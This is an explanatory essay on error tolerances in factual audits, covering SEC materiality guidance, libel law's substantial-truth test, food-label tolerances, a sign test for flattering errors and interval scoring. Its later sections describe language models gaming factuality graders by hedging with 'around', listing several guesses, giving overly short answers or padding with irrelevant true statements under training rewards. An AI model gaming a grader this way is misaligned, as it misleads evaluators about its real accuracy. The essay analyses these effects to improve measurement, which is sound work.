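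Some companies and their auditors used to assume that an error below 5% was immaterial unless something egregious, such as theft by senior managers, lay behind it. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, rejected that assumption in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). (Such bulletins give the staff's interpretation and are not rules of the Commission.)

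In their example, a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4%. No single item is off by more than 5%, so the managers and the outside auditor decide that the accounts can stand. The staff have no objection to 5% as a first screen, but they think it is only the beginning of the analysis. The auditor still has to ask whether correcting the error would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. According to the staff, an error below 5% may well be material if, for example, it

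- turns a loss into a profit,
- hides a change in the trend of earnings or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts,
- makes the company appear to comply with a regulation or the terms of a loan,
- increases the managers' pay, for instance by triggering a bonus, or
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

If a company takes in €100 million and spends €100.5 million, it has lost half a million. If it overstates its revenue by only 1%, it can report a profit of half a million instead.

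In several of these cases, as in the referendum, people act on whether a figure is above or below some threshold, and the error moves the figure across it. A fact-checker can often test for this without guessing what readers care about, because many thresholds are public, such as a quorum, a speed limit or a rival candidate's total. She only has to check whether the threshold falls between the claimed value and the reference value.

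The staff also consider how precisely anyone could have known the figure. A company can usually work out what it owes its suppliers more accurately than what a lawsuit will cost it, so an error that is material in the first figure may be trivial in the second. This is a better reason for a wide tolerance than the size of the number, which Haas and colleagues mostly used.

In the staff's view, intent can be strong evidence that an error is material, though it doesn't make the error material by itself. Managers who deliberately adjust their earnings presumably expect investors to care about the difference. A deliberate error can also be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because a separate law requires companies to keep accurate books in reasonable detail.

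Materiality is hard to apply consistently because it depends on judgement. In 1980, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, declined to reduce it to a formula. According to the SEC staff, the board knew of one study in which auditors' judgements of materiality were not uniform, and of another that suggested many auditors used a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income. They may well have used it because it made their judgements agree.

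### The gist of a story

US defamation law has a similar idea, called substantial truth, which the Supreme Court explained in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a magazine profile by Janet Malcolm, claiming that she had attributed to him things he never said. In one disputed passage, he calls himself the greatest analyst who ever lived.

The court had to decide when an altered quotation counts as false. It ruled that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Masson had proposed a stricter rule, under which any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar or syntax would count. The justices rejected it because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with a recording tidy it up. They also rejected a lower court's looser rule, which protected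 any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's own words.

They based this on a general principle of libel law, which overlooks minor inaccuracies if "the substance, the gist, the sting" of the charge is true. The test is whether the statement would have affected the reader's mind differently from the truth. A newspaper report that an official stole €52,000 has the same effect as the truth if he stole €50,000, but a different effect if he only filed the €50,000 under the wrong heading.

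Media companies still rely on this defence. *Gist of It* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Troy Taylor, a former Stanford football coach, who accuses the sports network ESPN of misstating and exaggerating allegations that he bullied female staff. ESPN says its reporting was right in essence, even if it was technically inaccurate. The case shows a weakness of the test, since the two sides can agree that a detail is wrong and still disagree about whether it changes the gist.

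An auditor who borrows the test should remember that libel law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputations. A story that gives the wrong year for a real fraud conviction may do the fraudster no extra harm, but it could mislead a historian.

Accountants and judges also classify small errors differently. Accountants count a 1% overstatement as a misstatement whether or not it is material, while judges in libel cases don't treat a minor inaccuracy as a falsehood at all. An auditor who follows the accountants can report how many claims were wrong and how many of those errors mattered. If she follows the judges, she reports only how many claims were false, and doesn't count the claim of 8,333 volunteers among them.

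### Tolerances that point one way

Sometimes an error matters only in one direction. If the last train leaves at 23:35, a traveller who reads "23:40" will miss it, while one who reads "23:30" will wait five minutes. An auditor could sensibly accept a time that is ten minutes too early and reject one that is a minute too late.

US rules for food labels work like this. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, describes how inspectors check a label. They take 12 packages, each from a different randomly chosen shipping case, and analyse the combined contents. The limit then depends on the nutrient. Here is what it means for some typical label values:

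| Nutrient | Amount on the label | The food passes if it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C, added by the manufacturer | 60 mg | at least 60 mg |
| Vitamin C, naturally present | 60 mg | at least 48 mg |
| Sodium | 200 mg | at most 240 mg |
| Calories | 250 | at most 300 |

The numerical limit applies only to shortfalls for vitamins, minerals and protein, and only to excesses for calories, sugars, fats and sodium. The rules allow "reasonable" deviations in the other direction, within good manufacturing practice, without setting a percentage. The tolerance is narrower for added nutrients, because a manufacturer can control how much vitamin C goes into a drink more easily than how much an orange contains.

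For naturally occurring nutrients and for those with an upper limit, inspectors also allow a guard band in the manufacturer's favour. They take no action if a result is outside the limit by less than the laboratory method's recognised variability.

The 20% is a share of the amount claimed on the label, just as financial auditors calculate taints as shares of the claimed amount. If a label gives 200 mg of sodium and the food contains 240 mg, the true amount is 20% above the claim, but the claim is about 17% below the true amount.

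### Whose stakes count?

The main objection to this is that the stakes vary from reader to reader. Many people with kidney disease have to limit their potassium. Because potassium is a mineral, a food may contain somewhat more of it than the label gives, and an error in that direction is dangerous for these readers.

For almost any small error, an auditor can imagine a reader it would harm. If she looks for such readers after seeing the claims, she can fail any speaker she dislikes.

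She can meet both objections by choosing the use before she starts scoring. For example, before checking a food database, she might announce that she will score it for people who are trying to eat less salt. Others can disagree with that choice but still check her verdicts. If two uses matter, she can score the same claims for each and publish two falsehood rates, which takes little extra work once she has recorded the errors. Financial auditors also choose a use, because they judge errors with a reasonable investor in mind.

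This works less well for a general encyclopedia or a chatbot, whose readers want facts for many different purposes. The auditor can still choose a few common uses, but she should then say that her falsehood rates apply only to those uses and don't measure the chatbot's general accuracy.

### Ten errors that all flatter the speaker

A speaker who knows the tolerance can also deliberately make an error almost as large as it allows. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes a complaint from before the SEC staff's bulletin that companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then call them immaterial. The SEC staff think investors would want to know if a company regularly misstated its earnings by just under a threshold.

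Such errors can add up. Suppose a company has revenue of €100 million and costs of €90 million, so its profit is €10 million. If it overstates revenue by 4% and understates costs by 4%, both figures pass with a 5% band, but they imply a profit of 104 − 86.4 = €17.6 million, which is 76% too high. The staff therefore want auditors to consider errors together as well as one at a time. They also warn against letting errors cancel out. If a company overstates revenue and costs by the same amount, the profit is right, but the accounts can still mislead anyone interested in its sales.

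A fixed band can't detect this pattern, because each claim passes individually. The auditor can look for it by testing the direction of the errors:

1. Before looking at the reference values, decide for each claim which direction of error would flatter the speaker. For a government, that might be too high for jobs and too low for crime.
2. Set aside claims that are exactly right and claims where neither direction is flattering.
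3. Count the remaining errors, *n*, and the number of those that flatter the speaker, *k*.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce at least *k* flattering errors, if each error were equally likely to go either way.

The last step is the same calculation as for coin tosses. The probability of getting ten heads in ten tosses is (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so if ten independent errors all flatter the speaker, chance would produce that about once in 1,000 times. With fewer flattering errors, the evidence weakens quickly:

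| Flattering errors out of ten | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 5.5% |
| 7 | 17% |

More claims make the test much more sensitive. Seven flattering errors out of ten could easily be chance, but 70 or more out of 100 would happen by chance only about once in 25,000 times.

The first step is necessary because a flattering error can be too high or too low. If a minister overstates the number of new jobs and understates the number of burglaries, the median of his signed errors may be close to zero. The auditor can see his bias only by counting both kinds of error as flattering.

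The test assumes that the errors are independent. If a speaker took all ten figures from one optimistic press release, he may have made only the single mistake of trusting it. The test also assumes that each error could have gone either way, but someone who claims that all 50 states signed an agreement can only be wrong by being too high. An auditor who tests 1,000 honest speakers with ten errors each should also expect about one of them to have ten flattering errors by luck.

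Even a clear result rules out only chance. The speaker may have rounded dishonestly, or he may sincerely prefer sources that agree with him, and either has the same effect on someone who relies on his figures.

Inspectors of packaged goods have a rule that addresses such bias. *Handbook 133* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows a single package to contain less than the labeled amount, within a limit, but requires the average for the whole lot to be at least that amount. Without the requirement on the average, a packer could slightly underfill every bag of flour and still comply.

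An equivalent factual audit would allow each claim an error of up to 5% and require that the errors don't favour the speaker on average. The auditor would need to allow for luck, since even honest errors rarely average exactly zero in a small sample. NIST does this with a standard sampling plan that gives a lot meeting the average requirement a 95% chance of passing. It also exempts packages labelled with 50 items or fewer, such as egg cartons, from the average requirement. A carton made for twelve eggs can be short by one but can hardly contain thirteen, so honest packers would average slightly below the label.

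### Between one and a million

A speaker can round in his own favour, or he can make all his claims so vague that his falsehood rate is close to zero. "Between one and a million volunteers served in 2019", for example, is true but useless.

Graders can refuse to reward answers shaped to fit the tolerance by counting them as not attempted. The *SimpleQA Verified* grader does this with "around 100k" when the reference answer is 120,000, but it has to mark a plain "100k" incorrect. Adding "around" therefore keeps a wrong answer out of a falsehood rate. It also shouldn't lower the score when the model is right, because "around 120k" is still inside the accepted range.

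Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. Its falsehood rate is 50%, and so is its F1 score, the measure that Haas and colleagues report. Now suppose it adds "around" to all its numerical answers, and the grader therefore marks 200 of the 500 wrong answers as not attempted. The falsehood rate falls to 300 ÷ 800 = 37.5%, and F1 rises to 2 × 500 ÷ (1,000 + 800) = 55.6%. The model knows no more than before. (This assumes that all 200 numbers were close enough for "around" to be defensible.)

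Expressing doubt doesn't help a model in the same way. One of the grader's examples asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The answer "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" counts as incorrect because it gives a wrong name. If a model gives the right names and adds that it isn't sure, the answer counts as correct. The grader therefore ignores words that express how confident the model is, but takes into account words that widen the claim.

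Some models list several guesses. The answer "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" contains the right pair, but the grader marks it as not attempted because the model doesn't choose one. If a model lists several candidates and then gives one as its final answer, the grader judges only that one. Haas and colleagues wrote this rule to prevent models from getting credit by listing guesses until one is right, and it does. But a model that would otherwise have chosen the wrong pair still lowers its falsehood rate by listing three, because its answer is marked as not attempted instead of incorrect.

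A falsehood rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of questions that the model attempted. These are the results of two small OpenAI models from 2025 on the 1,000 questions:

| | GPT-5 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 404 | 965 |
| Correct answers | 173 | 230 |
| Incorrect answers | 231 | 735 |
| Falsehood rate | 57.2% | 76.2% |

GPT-5 Mini has the lower falsehood rate, with about 500 fewer false answers and 57 fewer correct ones. Its lower number of correct answers isn't necessarily a sign of evasiveness, since a model should abstain when it lacks the answer.

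### Measuring informativeness

TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as true, so Lin and colleagues also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave the true but uninformative reply "You smash a mirror". The largest version's answer was informative, but it falsely predicted seven years of bad luck.

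The gap between people and models was wider on this second measure. A human participant answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. Of all their answers, 87% of the person's were both true and informative, compared with 21% of the model's. About 37% of the model's answers were therefore true but uninformative, compared with 7% of the person's. Scoring only for truth would have overstated how useful the model was.

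A yes-or-no judgement of informativeness works well for "No comment" but not for ranges. "Between 8,000 and 8,600 volunteers" is more informative than "between 5,000 and 10,000", which is more informative than "between one and a million". A grader with only two labels has to give at least two of these answers the same label.

### The interval score

Statisticians have a way of scoring ranges that takes both width and accuracy into account. The auditor asks for a range that the speaker is, say, 90% sure contains the true value. Write *l* for its lower end, *u* for its upper end and α for the probability he leaves outside it, here 0.1. The interval score is

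score = (*u* − *l*) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the range to the true value)

The distance is zero if the true value is inside the range. Low scores are good. With α = 0.1, the speaker pays one point for each unit of width and 20 points for each unit by which he misses. For the 8,282 volunteers, four answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Width | Missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 to 8,400 | 100 | 18 | 100 + 20 × 18 = 460 |
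| 8,000 to 8,600 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 8,333 exactly | 0 | 51 | 20 × 51 = 1,020 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0 | 999,999 |

An audit that counts only falsehoods would pass the second and fourth answers and fail the other two. The interval score ranks the range from one to a million last by far. It also ranks the first answer above the second, because a narrow range that just misses the true value can be more useful than a wide one that contains it.

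The speaker can't improve his expected score by giving a wider or narrower range than he believes is right. Raising the upper end by one always adds one point to his penalty, but it removes 20 points if the true value lies above the range. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only while he thinks the probability that the true value lies above the range is more than 1 in 20, or 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. He does best by leaving 5% on each side, which gives the 90% range that the auditor asked for.

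Scores in different units can't be added together, but for positive quantities the auditor can solve this by first taking the logarithms of the true value and both ends of the range. She also has to choose α, which sets the penalty for a miss. With α = 0.5, a miss adds only four points per unit, so "8,333 exactly" would score 204 and rank ahead of "8,000 to 8,600", which would still score 600.

The bigger limitation is that the interval score needs a range with a stated probability. People rarely give one in ordinary text, and "around 8,000" doesn't even have clear ends. The score is therefore better suited to tests in which the auditor can ask for 90% ranges than to audits of existing text.

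### What happens when models train on factuality

Two studies from 2025 suggest that models learn to evade a factuality measure when developers use it as a training reward. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common failure in which the model reduced its errors by giving answers that were too short or contained too little information.

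The researchers tried two extra rewards to correct this. The first used a second language model to compare each answer with the original model's answer and give a point if the new one was more informative, whether or not it was accurate. This didn't make the answers longer. The researchers suspect that the original answers contained so many fabrications that the second model still rewarded the short, accurate ones, despite its instructions. The other reward was based on the number of claims, so the model lost credit for giving less detail than the original. This made the answers longer but raised the risk of false claims. The researchers conclude that developers have to choose between detail and accuracy based on what the application needs.

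*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found nearly the opposite form of evasion. When the reward depended on accuracy and the amount of detail, the model added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This padding raised both measures, as Evans and colleagues had warned it would. But in the worst case, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 36.9% of comparisons.

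Adding a reward for relevance largely solved the problem. The judge then preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time, and the share of accurate claims was 23.1 percentage points higher than the original model's. With more weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original and its accuracy was still 22 points higher, but the judge preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time. An auditor who looked only at accuracy and the number of claims would have judged this version better.

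These results are about how much a model includes in its answers. They aren't evidence that training makes models replace exact figures with vague ones, though a reward that grades "around 100k" more leniently than "100k" creates an incentive to do so. An auditor could test for this by asking a model the same numerical questions before and after such training and comparing how often it uses words like "around" and how wide its ranges are.
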